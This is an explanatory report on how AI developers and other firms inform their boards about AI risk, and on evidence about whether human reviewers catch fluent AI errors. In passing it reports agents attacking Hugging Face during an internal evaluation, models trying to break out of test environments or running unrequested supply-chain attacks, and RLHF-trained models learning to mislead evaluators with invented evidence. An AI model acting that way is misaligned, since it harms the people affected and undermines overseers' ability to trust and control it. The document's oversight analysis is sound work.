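How much of this a company needs depends on what its software can do without a person's involvement. At the insurer, a handler still sends every letter, so the quarterly page and the 24-hour rule are probably enough if the handlers catch the errors. Once its agents can act on other people's systems, the insurer also needs automatic limits and someone awake with the authority to stop the agents.

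## How frontier AI developers report to their boards

The hypothetical insurer can check a letter against the customer's policy for errors. A frontier AI developer often learns what its newest model can do only by testing it, and its directors depend on the people who run the tests. Since a summit in Seoul in 2024, twelve AI companies have published frontier safety frameworks. These policies set out which dangerous abilities the company looks for, what protections those abilities require, and who decides whether to go ahead. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) grades all twelve. The frameworks are the best public evidence of what these companies' boards receive.

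### Anthropic

Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, gives its Risk Reports to its board and to the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body that can elect and remove some of the directors. Under the version of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) that took effect on 8 July, the company publishes a report every three to six months. Each report covers a few catastrophic dangers, such as a model that helps someone make a biological weapon or that sabotages the company's own work. For each danger, it gives the evidence and the protections in place.

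Specialists on the staff draft the report and colleagues criticise it. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee in charge of carrying out the policy, then decide whether the assessment is adequate and whether development or release can go ahead. They send their decision, the report and the criticism to the board and the Trust. The criticism is valuable because directors rarely see the objections that staff raised before the executives signed, but it reaches them after the executives have decided.

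The exception is a decision that rests largely on a comparison with competitors. Anthropic may conclude that the danger from AI across the industry is high but that its own models add little to it. If this argument plays a major role, the board and the Trust must both approve the Risk Report. A veto makes sense here because the argument will always be convenient for a company racing its competitors. However, the policy does not specify who judges whether the argument played a major role.

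The board also gets a quarterly update on staff reports of possible breaches of the policy, including those the company investigated and dismissed, so a manager can't keep a complaint from the directors by deciding it is unfounded. If a complaint concerns the Responsible Scaling Officer, at least one director receives it directly.

Outside review is rarer. The policy requires it only when a model could automate or dramatically speed up AI research and the public version of the report omits information an outside researcher would need. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the research organisation GovAI, describes the first condition as a very high bar. Since April, the Trust can also request a review, and it must approve the reviewers (Anthropic, 2026). A reviewer gets the report within a week of the board receiving it and has 30 days to comment, so directors will probably read management's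 version well before the outside opinion. Anthropic would like to reverse that order but has not promised to.

Anthropic's policy no longer ties a board paper to each model release. Under the 2025 version that Stelling and colleagues graded, the Trust received each deployment decision, with the report on the model's safeguards, before Anthropic went ahead. A Risk Report now covers all the company's public models together and does not accompany each release. The Trust still gets regular briefings, and the board may well hear about releases in other ways.

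The February 2026 rewrite also dropped the earlier promise to keep risk at an acceptable level whatever competitors did. Anthropic argues that if careful developers pause alone, the least careful ones set the pace. In a personal post, *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Anthropic employee Karnofsky (2026) points out that the company could always revise the policy, even if readers took it for a binding commitment. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz concludes more harshly, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, that the arrangement rests on trust because Anthropic can change the contents at any time. Only the board can approve such changes, after consulting the Trust. The directors' firmest power is therefore over the rules, which the executives apply.

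### OpenAI

Under OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, staff put test results into a Capabilities Report and planned protections into a Safeguards Report. Both go to the Safety Advisory Group, an internal panel that advises management. Management then decides, and can do so without the group's participation. The board's Safety and Security Committee "will be given visibility into processes" and can review decisions and require reports. The board can reverse management's decisions.

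Anthropic's directors receive the report whether or not they ask for it. Under OpenAI's written framework, the committee has to know what to ask for, though it may receive every report in practice. The right to ask may not be enough, since the directors of Star Entertainment were also free to ask about Suncity.

The Decoder reported that OpenAI had set up the committee as an independent oversight body. Its chair is Zico Kolter, a machine-learning professor at Carnegie Mellon University, and the other original members were a technology executive, a retired general and a former general counsel of Sony. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, sat on an earlier version of the committee. According to an Associated Press interview with Kolter in Fortune (2025), the committee can halt a release it finds unsafe. Kolter declined to say whether it had ever done so, citing confidentiality. Under commitments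 OpenAI made to Delaware's attorney general when it restructured in October 2025, the committee can halt a release even if the framework would allow it.

A veto on releases cannot prevent harm that happens before release. The agents that attacked Hugging Face were taking part in an internal evaluation, which required no release decision. The board could use its wider power to reverse management's decisions about training and testing, but only if somebody told the directors in time.

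### Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI

The other three leading developers describe much less. Google DeepMind's framework refers to "appropriate corporate governance bodies" that review changes to it, without naming them. Meta's mentions a leadership team that takes part in decisions. Meta also commits to stop development if its protections fail, but the commitment applies to models that "uniquely enable" a catastrophe, so it might not cover a model as dangerous as one a rival already sells. Under xAI's framework, the company "may" shut a system down temporarily if the risks are serious enough. Stelling and colleagues found no structured reporting to xAI's senior management or board.

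| Developer | Who decides | The board's part under the framework |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer | Receives Risk Reports after the decision; must approve, with the Trust, if the case rests largely on competitors' risk |
| OpenAI | Management, with advice from the Safety Advisory Group | Can require reports and reverse decisions; its committee can halt releases |
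| Google DeepMind | Unnamed governance bodies review the framework | Little or none described |
| Meta | Leadership team | Little or none described |
| xAI | Unclear | None described |

The last three rows reflect the frameworks as Stelling and colleagues graded them. They leave out arrangements the companies make outside those frameworks, such as the Meta board committee that oversees AI. Any board can also dismiss its chief executive.

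### Grading the frameworks

Stelling and colleagues scored each company from 0 to 100% on 65 criteria adapted from practice in industries such as aviation and nuclear power, giving lower marks for wording that used "may" rather than "will". One researcher scored each group of criteria and others reviewed the scores. Overall scores ranged from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic, with a median of 18%. The median for governance was 20%, but a company that adopted the best provision among its peers on every governance criterion would have scored 75%.

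| Developer | Governance overall | Board-level risk committee | Internal audit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 49% | 25% | 25% |
| OpenAI | 35% | 90% | 0% |
| xAI | 16% | 10% or less | 10% |
| Meta | 15% | 10% or less | 0% |
| Google DeepMind | 12% | 10% or less | 10% |
| Median of all twelve | 20% | 10% or less | 0% |

On reporting risk upwards, OpenAI and Anthropic both scored 75%, Amazon 50% and xAI zero. The criterion covers reports to senior management as well as the board, so a high score does not show that the board gets good reports. OpenAI earned its 75% for reports to its Safety Advisory Group, which is part of management. The Korean company Naver, which matched OpenAI's 90% for a board committee, has the plainest rule, under which the board or its risk committee makes the final decision.

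The study grades companies on their promises, so a company can score well and then break them. xAI released Grok 4 without the document that normally reports a model's test results, although its framework promised to share those results. The graders also have interests in the outcome. Their organisation, SaferAI, helped write the framework of G42, an Emirati company that came third, and three of them, Campos, Murray and Papadatos, co-wrote the proposal that the criteria come from. Another grader might reasonably lower a score from 50% to 25%, but seven of the frameworks contain no internal audit commitment, and graders are unlikely to disagree about that.

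### Who stopped the models in 2026

OpenAI paused some of its most advanced training for two weeks after the Hugging Face attack. On 7 August it announced that it could not rule out "critical" hacking ability in Astra, its next model, and paused internal work that did not meet stricter security rules, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026). "Critical" is the highest level in OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, and OpenAI has committed to halt further development at that level if it lacks adequate protections.

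According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, published on 1 September 2026, the company restarted a large training run for future versions of Astra on 28 August. Four days later it declared that Astra had reached the Critical level and that its safeguards were good enough for release. OpenAI uses "we" throughout when describing its decisions, and mentions neither its board nor the Safety and Security Committee.

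Stopping was probably easier than restarting, because Hugging Face was in the news. Restarting required someone to judge that the new protections were sufficient, and management had a large commercial interest in the answer. The framework allowed the committee to review that judgment. The committee may have done so thoroughly, but board committees rarely publish their work, so outsiders can't tell whether it challenged the restart or only read about it afterwards.

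Two sets of tests suggest why the difference matters. OpenAI put its models in a simulated hacking test and counted how often they tried to break into the surrounding security systems instead of solving the task. The older GPT-5.6 Sol tried in 56% of tests and Astra in none, and OpenAI called Astra its most aligned model to date. On 28 September The Next Web reported tests by the UK's AI Security Institute in which a pre-release Astra carried out a simulated supply-chain attack that nobody had asked for in 29.2% of runs, compared with 6.3% for Sol. Both sets of tests ran without the usual cyber safeguards, but they measured different things, and a more capable model will complete more attacks partly because it has more skill. But a director who saw only the company's figures would have ranked Astra as the safer model, the reverse of the ranking in the institute's tests.

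Anthropic held in mid-August that it did not need to pause its most capable models if it followed the safeguards in a 186-page report, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). On 31 August it disclosed that it had halted outside cyber evaluations and paused its riskier training environments for several weeks. These steps were narrower than pausing the models, and under Anthropic's policy the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer could order them themselves.

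In late September OpenAI again paused training of its latest models, the Associated Press reported. Reuters then reported that it had shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which in internal tests did not reliably stay within its authorised scope. It is apparently not public whether the safety committee ordered this, endorsed it or learned of it later. That would be among the first things to establish in a shareholder's oversight claim. Anthropic and OpenAI are both Delaware companies, and few risks seem more central to their business than a model that acts outside its limits.

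### What laws and the White House accord add

The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI is a voluntary way for developers to show that they comply with the EU AI Act's rules for the most capable models. *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (Gomez, Buick and colleagues, 2025) explains that a company that signs must assign responsibility for checking whether it adequately identifies, reduces and monitors its most serious risks, and must report the results to its management body or an equivalent, such as the board. The company can choose who does the checking. The Code comes closer than any of the financial regulators' texts to requiring the assurance that the insurer's directors lacked, but Meta refused to sign it in July 2025.

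California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish a framework that also covers models they use only internally. A company that breaks its own framework can be fined up to $1 million per violation, although Stelling and colleagues think it is unclear what would count as a violation. The penalty gives companies a reason to make weaker commitments, such as promising only to "consider" something, because these are harder to break.

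The Californian law's whistleblowing rules are more useful to directors. Large developers must give staff an anonymous channel for reporting dangers, and must share the reports and the company's responses with officers and directors at least once a quarter. Directors therefore see warnings from staff as well as executives' summaries. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, focuses more on reporting to the state than to boards. Its main addition is a duty to report safety incidents to the authorities within 72 hours.

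On 29 September 2026 President Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. It covers internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee, according to the Associated Press. The accord is voluntary and nobody can enforce it in court, though Trump described it as "morally binding".

The three subjects closely match the gaps in the frameworks. Nine of the twelve scored 10% or less for a board-level risk committee, and Anthropic, which scored 25%, had no designated committee. An auditor's contribution will depend on what the company asks it to assess. Anthropic already commissions an outside review of its policy roughly once a year, but the review covers "procedural compliance, not substantive outcomes". The reviewer can confirm that the Risk Report reached the board on time, but is not asked to judge whether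 the report was right.

### What OpenAI's directors were told before November 2023

OpenAI's board dismissed Altman on 17 November 2023, saying he "was not consistently candid in his communications with the board". Most of the staff threatened to leave. Altman returned within a week, and most of the directors who had removed him left.

Helen Toner, one of those directors, said on a podcast in May 2024 that the board had learned of ChatGPT's launch from Twitter. She also said that Altman had given the directors inaccurate information about the company's few formal safety processes, so they could not know how well those processes worked. The second complaint is more serious for a board, because directors can read about a product launch in the news but have no comparable outside source on an internal safety process.

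The new board hired the law firm WilmerHale to investigate. OpenAI's summary of the review, published in March 2024, attributed the dismissal to a breakdown of trust between the directors and Altman, not to concerns about product safety. The investigators found that his conduct did not require his removal. Bret Taylor, the new chair, pointed to this review when he answered Toner. The two accounts conflict less than they seem to, because the summary explains why the board acted but does not settle whether particular statements to the directors were accurate.

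Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder and director, had voted for the dismissal. In an October 2025 deposition for Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI, he confirmed that he had written a 52-page memo for the independent directors that accused Altman of a consistent pattern of lying. Most of the material came from Mira Murati, then the chief technology officer, and he had not checked some of it with the people concerned. He accepted that he had treated second-hand knowledge as knowledge.

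His testimony confirms that a senior insider told the directors that the chief executive was misleading them. But it also weakens their evidence, because it shows that much of it was one executive's word about another. The directors had few means of checking the claims themselves, and they settled the matter by dismissing the chief executive.

Schuett (2024), in *Frontier AI developers need an internal audit function*, finds it difficult to tell what internal audit would have changed in the episode. Internal auditors could not have settled whether Altman was honest, but they could have told the board which safety processes existed and whether staff followed them, so the directors would not have depended on Altman for that information.

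### The case for internal audit

Schuett wants a head of internal audit to tell the board how far to trust what the executives report. At an AI developer, the head of internal audit would have to check the tests behind the safety claims. Schuett gives four reasons these tests may mislead.

- The company may never have tested for the dangerous ability.
- Results from a laboratory may not carry over to real use.
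- The people who run the tests may also be building the model, and may want to release it.
- Most tests record what a model does without explaining why, so they would fail if a model behaved differently when it detected a test.

In October 2024 Anthropic published its shortfalls from the first year under its policy, which illustrate what such checks might find. One set of evaluations was three days late. In others, staff had left out basic techniques for drawing out a model's full ability, such as letting it reason step by step or taking the best of several attempts. An auditor could have found the delay by checking the dates, but it hardly mattered. The missing techniques could make a model look less capable than it was and a board paper more reassuring than it should have been, and only somebody who understood the testing would have noticed. Anthropic found both problems itself and judged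 that they posed minimal risk.

Gomez and colleagues distinguish audits of the model itself, audits of the systems around it (such as access controls and monitoring), and audits of governance (such as the rules for approving a release). Audits of the model give the most direct evidence of danger, but they need scarce specialists and soon go out of date as people find new ways around the safeguards. Audits of governance are cheap and stay valid longer, but they can show only that the right people made the decision. The paper recommends different frequencies for different audits. It cites an estimate that major models appear about every 110 days, so auditing one model each year would miss roughly two releases out of three.

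Access is also difficult, because an auditor who can read the code and test logs will do better work, but each additional person with that access raises the risk of a leak. Gomez and colleagues favour an employee as head of audit, with outside specialists who see only what they need. This gives up some independence for security, since the company would pay the head of audit's salary.

Schuett concedes three limits of internal audit. First, audits cause delays. OpenAI spent six months testing GPT-4 before releasing it, and an auditor who found flaws in the methods might have added weeks or months. Second, executives find informal ways to influence auditors. At Star, the general counsel who had kept quiet about Suncity eventually ran internal audit as well. Third, few people know both auditing and frontier AI. In response to the concern about delay, Schuett cites Alphabet, which lost $100 billion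 in market value after its chatbot made mistakes in a public demonstration, but that example involves embarrassment and has little relevance to catastrophic risk.

The evidence is also indirect. Schuett cites studies that link internal audit with stronger controls and better fraud prevention in other companies, most of which have decades of accounting practice behind them. No working example at a frontier developer was available to either paper. Alphabet and Meta already have internal auditors, but their frameworks give those auditors little or no role in AI risk. OpenAI and Anthropic are preparing to list their shares, and the New York Stock Exchange requires every listed company to have an internal audit function, but the rule does not require auditors to examine model tests.

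### Evaluators inside the company

On 12 September 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, proposed that developers let outside evaluators work inside their companies, and committed Anthropic to it. Altman pledged that OpenAI would do the same, ANI reported. The research organisations METR and Redwood Research had examined the Hugging Face attack only after it happened. An evaluator working inside the company would be present before anything went wrong and would see the tests as staff ran them.

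How much a board gains from evaluators depends on who hears from them first. If the evaluators report to the safety team, their findings reach the directors through the same executives as before. The committee chair could instead meet the evaluators alone every quarter, as she should with the head of internal audit.

Stelling and colleagues gave all twelve frameworks 0% on letting outside evaluators report without interference. Anthropic's current policy is better on this point. Reviewers of its Risk Reports must have no financial interest in the company, and they may publish anything except confidential information, including concerns about how Anthropic treated them. But those terms cover reviewers of a written report, and the July policy makes no provision for embedded evaluators.

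Even an independent evaluator may be reading evidence that a model produced. Anthropic's policy anticipates a stage at which AI systems do much of the research and analysis behind the company's risk assessments, and may be able to manipulate that work. The policy recommends that developers at that stage consider that much of the key evidence may be suspect, but a person would still have to notice what was wrong with it.

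## Whether people notice when fluent AI output is wrong

In 2010 Parasuraman and Manzey reviewed experiments on how people supervise machines in aviation, medicine and the military. According to *When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution* (2026), they distinguished complacency, relying on a machine's advice, from automation bias, adopting the advice without checking it independently. They explained that both occur because people have limited attention and give less of it to a machine that is usually right. Language models add a further difficulty because their advice comes with a well-written explanation that makes it more believable.

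A company that relies on reviewers needs to know how many errors they catch today, whether they will still catch them after two years with the tool, and whether they would notice if their own performance had got worse. Researchers have tested these questions mostly on doctors, programmers and consultants, so directors of the hypothetical insurer have to judge how far the results apply to claims handlers.

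### Consultants and a convincing wrong answer

In the best-known experiment, run at Boston Consulting Group in 2023, Dell'Acqua, McFowland and colleagues (2026, *Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier*) gave 373 of the firm's consultants a spreadsheet of brand sales and a set of interview notes, and asked which brand had the most potential for growth. The spreadsheet looked complete, but details in the interviews changed the answer. Ethan Mollick, one of the researchers, wrote on his blog One Useful Thing that they used GPT-4's blind spots to design a problem that people could solve but that the model would answer wrongly and convincingly.

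Of the consultants who worked without AI, 84.5% recommended the right brand, compared with 70.6% of those who used GPT-4 (the April 2023 version). A third group used GPT-4 after receiving videos and documents on how to use it well, and only 60% of them were right. The gap between the two AI groups could be chance (p = 0.08), but a board has little reason to assume that a training course makes staff more sceptical. The consultants who used AI also spent less time on the case, about 31 minutes without the training and 26 with it, compared with 38 for those who worked without AI.

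The researchers then asked graders who did not know the right answer to score how coherent each recommendation was. Recommendations written with AI scored 6.9 and 7.3 out of 10, against 5.9 for the others, and AI raised the scores of wrong recommendations too. A partner who reviews a consultant's work before it goes to the client would therefore find a wrong recommendation better argued if the consultant had used AI.

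The experiment used a single case, chosen because the model failed at it, and a 2026 model might well solve it. On 18 other tasks, which suited GPT-4, a separate group of consultants produced better work with AI and did it about 25% faster. The 60% therefore applies to a case where the model was wrong, and is not an estimate of how often consultants who use AI are wrong in general. The consultants also worked through the problem themselves with a chatbot, while a claims handler receives a finished draft.

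### Models trained to win approval

Developers commonly train language models on human ratings. People rate a sample of outputs, a second model learns to predict the ratings, and the language model is then trained to produce output with high predicted ratings. If the raters miss some errors, this training can reward a convincing wrong answer as much as a right one.

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, tested whether reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) makes a model's errors harder to catch. Thirty-five people, many of them teachers, writers or editors, judged a model's answers to questions about long passages. They had three minutes per question to decide which of two answers was right. Ten computer science and engineering students had ten minutes per program to judge whether short programs worked, and could write and run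 their own tests. Everyone earned more for correct judgments. The researchers compared how well the same evaluators judged a model before and after RLHF, counting only questions that both versions got wrong.

| Task, and the ratings used in training | Wrong answers caught before training | Wrong answers caught after training |
|---|---|---|
| Reading questions, ratings of similar answers | 59% | 35% |
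| Reading questions, general chatbot ratings | 53% | 30% |
| Programming, a stand-in for human ratings | 70% | 52% |

People approved the model's answers more often, even though it had barely improved at the tasks. On the reading questions, the evaluators caught fewer wrong answers than a coin toss, which would have caught about half.

On the reading questions, the evaluators used their full three minutes with both versions. On the programs, they spent slightly longer with the trained model and wrote slightly more tests, so lack of effort does not explain the result. Training had changed the errors. Before training, the model sometimes defended one answer and then drifted to the other, which was easy to spot. Afterwards it argued consistently and invented more plausible evidence. Its faulty programs were harder to read, but they often passed every test the evaluators wrote.

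When Wen and colleagues rewarded a model for being correct instead of for seeming correct, it misled people far less often. Developers can therefore reduce the problem if they can establish the right answer. The models were also small, with seven billion parameters each, and current systems get far more of these questions right. But a handler at the insurer has less than two and a half minutes per draft, less time than any of these evaluators had.

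### Doctors and citations

The most informative recent study of experts is a dermatology paper, *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (Chanda, Wies and colleagues, 2026). It recruited 46 physicians from 21 countries. Each answered 16 questions alone and then saw answers from CORA, a system based on Meta's Llama-4 Scout that cites guidelines, textbooks and case reports. The physicians judged whether the sources supported CORA's answers and could then change their own.

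With CORA's help, their accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. They corrected 110 wrong answers but abandoned 23 right ones, which a hospital that looked only at the average would miss.

Reviewers matter most when they are right and the machine is wrong, which happened 48 times. The doctors kept their own answer in 31 of those cases (64.6%). They kept their own answer in 23 of the 25 cases where they thought none of the citations supported CORA, but in only 8 of the 23 where they thought at least one did.

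These numbers are small, and the convincing citations were not assigned at random, so some doctors may have judged a source supportive because the answer had persuaded them. But trusting the citations was usually sensible, since CORA was right on 92.9% of the questions where most of the raters found support and on 65.8% of the others. A busy claims handler would likewise be more likely to trust a draft letter refusing a flood claim if it cited a real clause number, even if the clause concerned something else.

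The doctors also had an advantage over most reviewers, because they had written down their own answers before seeing the machine's. A handler who starts from a finished draft has no earlier judgment to defend, so she may resist a wrong answer less often than they did.

Pathologists did much better in a trial of a lung-diagnosis model, described in *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026). The model was wrong in 120 of 5,264 readings done with AI. Pathologists corrected 477 diagnoses that they had got wrong without it and lost accuracy in only 32 readings. Of those 32, 12 met the trial's strict definition of harm from adopting a wrong AI answer, equal to a tenth of the model's errors. Pathologists did not necessarily catch the other 90%, because the definition excludes cases where they were also wrong without the model.

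### What helped, and what didn't

Expertise seems to help most when the expert can check the output directly against the evidence. The pathologists were judging the same tissue as the model. The consultants also had the evidence in their interview notes, but the model gave them a complete argument that made reading the notes feel unnecessary, and their elite qualifications did not protect them from its errors. Dell'Acqua and colleagues also cite an experiment by Choi and Schwarcz with law school exams, in which AI greatly helped the weakest students while the stronger ones did worse. Law exams are closer to an insurer's work, although the experiment tested how well students wrote answers, not how well they checked them.

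Doing better work with AI may take longer. *AI Consilium* (2026) summarises a randomised trial by Goh and colleagues in which doctors who used GPT-4 to plan patients' care scored higher than those who did not, but took more time. A company that brings in AI to save reviewers' time may therefore lose some of the benefit. In an earlier trial by the same group, access to GPT-4 did not significantly improve doctors' diagnostic reasoning, although GPT-4 did well on its own.

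Incentives did not stop people from accepting wrong answers in two experiments. Wen's evaluators earned up to nine dollars for a correct judgment on a program, and at Boston Consulting Group the weakest 5% of participants lost a credit that counted towards their annual bonus. But neither experiment included a group without incentives, so the incentives may still have helped.

On-screen explanations can also fail to protect people from AI errors. When Jabbour and colleagues showed clinicians AI recommendations with a deliberate, systematic bias, the clinicians' diagnoses became less accurate. *AI Consilium* reports that visual explanations of the AI's reasoning did not remove the effect. CORA's citations had a more mixed result, since doctors who read the sources and found no support almost always kept to their own judgment. Showing reviewers something they can check appears to be more useful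 than showing them why the AI is confident.

In the studies that *AI Consilium* reviews, doctors with a language model still outperform doctors alone on average across several kinds of diagnosis. A 2026 trial by Everett and colleagues also found that doctors did better with AI than without it, but they did not reliably beat the AI alone. They would have beaten it easily if they had caught its mistakes and accepted everything else, so doctors must be missing errors, overruling good advice, or both.

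### Why better models can make review harder

If the insurer's claims tool gets 4% of drafts wrong, a handler who reads 50 drafts a day sees about two errors daily, which keeps her alert. If the next version gets 0.4% wrong, she sees one a week. At 0.04% she sees one in ten weeks, and every draft she checks in between gives her more reason to think checking is a waste of time. On Parasuraman and Manzey's account of attention, a sensible person would check less. In an earlier experiment, which Mollick describes on his blog, Dell'Acqua similarly found that recruiters with high-quality AI became lazy and careless, and their own judgment got worse.

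The errors that remain also tend to be harder to see, because developers fix the mistakes that people notice, such as garbled sentences or contradictory arguments. A reviewer who has learned to look for those mistakes will find nothing wrong. In Wen's programming test, the model made fewer of the mistakes that evaluators usually looked for first, but it was no better at programming.

A more accurate model may still be the safer choice. If the current tool gets 4% of drafts wrong and handlers catch half of the errors, 2% of letters go out wrong. With a replacement that gets fewer than 2% of drafts wrong, fewer wrong letters would go out even if nobody checked the drafts, so directors should not keep a less accurate tool just to keep handlers alert.

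That comparison has two weaknesses. It treats all errors as equal, but the few that remain may fall mostly on one group, as the insurer's did on holders of an old flood policy. A company that trusts its tool also tends to use it more, so a lower error rate might not reduce the number of customers harmed if the tool writes twice as many letters or handles harder claims. Meanwhile, the board's papers still include the statement that a person reviews every letter, although the review adds less with each new version of the tool.

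### A company that doubled its output

Programmers have reviewed each other's work for decades, and their software records every review. In June 2025 the technology chief of a mid-sized software company told its engineers to use AI to double their output within a year, measured by merged pull requests per engineer. A pull request is a proposed change to the code, which a colleague normally reviews before anyone merges it into the product. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studied 196,212 pull requests by 802 developers from January 2024 to April 2026, a period that includes several generations of Anthropic's models up to Claude Opus 4.6.

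The company did not reach its target until the tenth month. Monthly pull requests per developer rose from 21 to 44, but in their main estimate, chosen to be conservative, the researchers attribute only a 1.46-fold increase to AI use, and some of their other methods give a smaller effect. Total pull requests tripled while the number of reviewers grew by half, so each reviewer had twice as much to read.

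| | Before | By April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Pull requests that a person reviewed | 89% | 68% |
| Pull requests on which a reviewer wrote a comment | about 39% | about 21% |
| Pull requests that an AI tool reviewed | about 19% | about 84% |
| Pull requests merged | 91% | 85% |

The median reviewer commented on about three pull requests a month throughout, and handled most of the extra demand by approving changes without comment. However, among similar changes by the same author in the same month, those labelled as AI-written received about 9% more human comments and took about 20% longer to get through review.

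The researchers describe the merge rate as essentially flat, though it fell slightly. Even a flat rate would be weak evidence about quality, because reviewers who check less also reject less. The revert rate is more informative, since engineers usually undo a merged change because it broke something. If weaker review had let in many more faults, one might expect more reverts, but their share of all pull requests fell slightly.

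That is good evidence against a sudden collapse. Engineers quickly undo a change that takes the product offline, so a flood of such changes would have shown up. It is much weaker evidence about less obvious faults, because engineers revert a change only if they notice the fault and choose to undo the change rather than repair it. Suppose a team merges 1,000 changes a month, 40 of them faulty, and its engineers notice and revert half of those. The revert rate is 2%. A year later the team merges 2,000 changes a month, 160 of them faulty, and its overloaded engineers notice and revert only a quarter. The revert rate is still 2%, but 120 faults remain in the product, up from 20.

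He and colleagues acknowledge that reverts miss defects, incidents and code that will be hard to maintain. Their bug-fix figures are less reassuring than the revert rate, because pull requests that fix bugs grew 2.6-fold per developer, compared with 1.8-fold for all pull requests. The engineers may have been clearing old faults or repairing new ones that AI introduced, and the data cannot show which. In the two weeks after an AI-written change, its author was no more likely to open a bug fix than a new feature in the same part of the code, which slightly favours the first explanation.

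Other evidence is mixed. *Vibe Coding* (2026) cites Faros AI data on 22,000 developers, among whom bugs per developer and incidents per pull request had grown several times faster than individual output by May 2026. Faros sells software for measuring engineering teams, so it benefits from alarming figures. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examined public code from 224 organisations that work on AI. People typically reviewed AI-written changes less often than other changes, with a median gap of 8.1 percentage points, but the gap disappeared once the analysis adjusted for how much each contributor had written. A minority of very heavy AI users therefore probably accounts for most of the gap, which would not be visible in a company average.

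*On Autopilot?* (2026) compared changes to open-source projects that people wrote with AI and changes that they wrote alone. Most of those written with AI closed without any explicit review. For these changes, contributors with little ownership of the code, who know it least, got approval faster and with less scrutiny than core members. The opposite was true of changes people wrote alone.

### Whether skill fades

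If the insurer switches off its drafting tool, the handlers must still be able to write letters themselves. They also need that skill to recognise a bad draft.

One warning comes from Budzyń and colleagues, who studied colonoscopies at four Polish centres that had introduced AI to help doctors spot polyps. They compared procedures done without the AI in the three months before it arrived and the three months after. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of the evidence in medicine, reports that 19 experienced doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancerous, in 28.4% of 795 procedures before and 22.4% of 648 after. The plausible range for the drop is 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points. But the researchers did not assign the AI at random, so a change in the mix of patients or the season could explain part of the fall.

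A Norwegian trial, *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026), found no such loss. It followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after they used AI. The six experienced doctors found a polyp of at least five millimetres in 28.3% of procedures before AI, 26.7% with it and 27.2% after it was removed. The seven less experienced doctors improved from 31.9% to 39.5% with AI and fell to 36.3% afterwards. The difference between their before and after rates almost disappeared once the researchers adjusted for which doctor did each procedure.

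The two studies conflict less than their headlines suggest. For the experienced Norwegian doctors, the odds of finding a polyp after the AI was removed were 0.93 times what they had been, with a plausible range of 0.76 to 1.12. The Polish figure for adenomas was 0.69, with a range of 0.53 to 0.89. A modest drop in detection would fit both ranges. The experienced Norwegians also found no more polyps with the AI than without it, so perhaps they never came to depend on it.

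People who learn a job using AI may be less able to notice when its output is wrong. Shen and Tamkin (2026), in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, ran a trial in which 52 mostly junior software engineers completed two tasks with a programming library new to them. Half could use an AI assistant. In a quiz afterwards, the AI group averaged 50% and the others 67%, according to Anthropic, whose fellowship programme supported the work. The AI group finished about two minutes sooner, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The gap in quiz scores was widest on debugging questions, which test whether someone can tell that code is wrong and why, as a reviewer must.

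The engineers' scores seemed to depend on how they used the assistant. InfoQ (2026) reported that those who asked it conceptual questions scored 65% or more, while those who let it write the code scored below 40%. But the engineers chose their own approach, so the more capable ones may simply have asked better questions. The trial lasted one session and measured learning, not forgetting, so it is weak evidence about a handler with twenty years' experience. It is more relevant to the handler the insurer hires next spring, who may never write a refusal letter from scratch.

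### Whether people know how well they do

*Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) describes a trial that METR ran in early 2025 with sixteen experienced open-source developers. The developers listed real tasks from their own projects, and the researchers randomly chose which ones they could use AI for. Tasks took 19% longer with AI, with a plausible range of 2% to 39%. *METR's developer productivity research* (Bowley, 2026) notes that the developers believed AI had made them faster.

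The slowdown is probably out of date. In February, METR (2026) published a second trial with 57 developers and more than 800 tasks. Ten developers from the original group finished about 18% faster with AI, and 47 new recruits about 4% faster, although the uncertainty range for each estimate still included a small slowdown. *Vibe Coding* wrongly describes the original group's estimate as essentially unchanged. METR calls the new figures very weak evidence because 30% to 50% of developers said they had held back tasks they didn't want to do without AI. It thinks the true speed-up is probably larger.

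The misjudgment is not outdated in the same way, because no later trial has shown that people now estimate the effect accurately. In a METR survey from May 2026, the median respondent claimed to work three times as fast with AI. METR's staff, who knew about the earlier gap between belief and measurement, gave the lowest estimates of how much value AI added to their work. This suggests that knowing about the bias makes people more cautious, though not necessarily accurate.

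Managers can make the same mistake when they judge staff by the work they do with AI. In a logic-puzzle experiment, *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026), people who had asked for AI help later solved 3.42 puzzles a minute without it, compared with 3.86 for those who had not. Their assisted scores overstated what they could do alone. Weaker players may have been more likely to ask for help, but a manager who saw only the assisted scores could not have known that either.

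A person can check speed against a clock, but Wen's evaluators were judging correctness. After the model's training, they more often marked wrong answers to reading questions as right with 100% confidence. If the insurer asked its handlers how many of the tool's errors they catch, the handlers could count only the errors they had noticed.

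## How a company can test its reviewers

Claims handlers can't count the errors they miss, so the company can plant known errors and count how many the handlers catch, or have someone else check the same work. Airports have planted fake threats in X-ray images of luggage for at least two decades, and researchers have published results on how well this measures screeners' performance.

### Fake threats at airports

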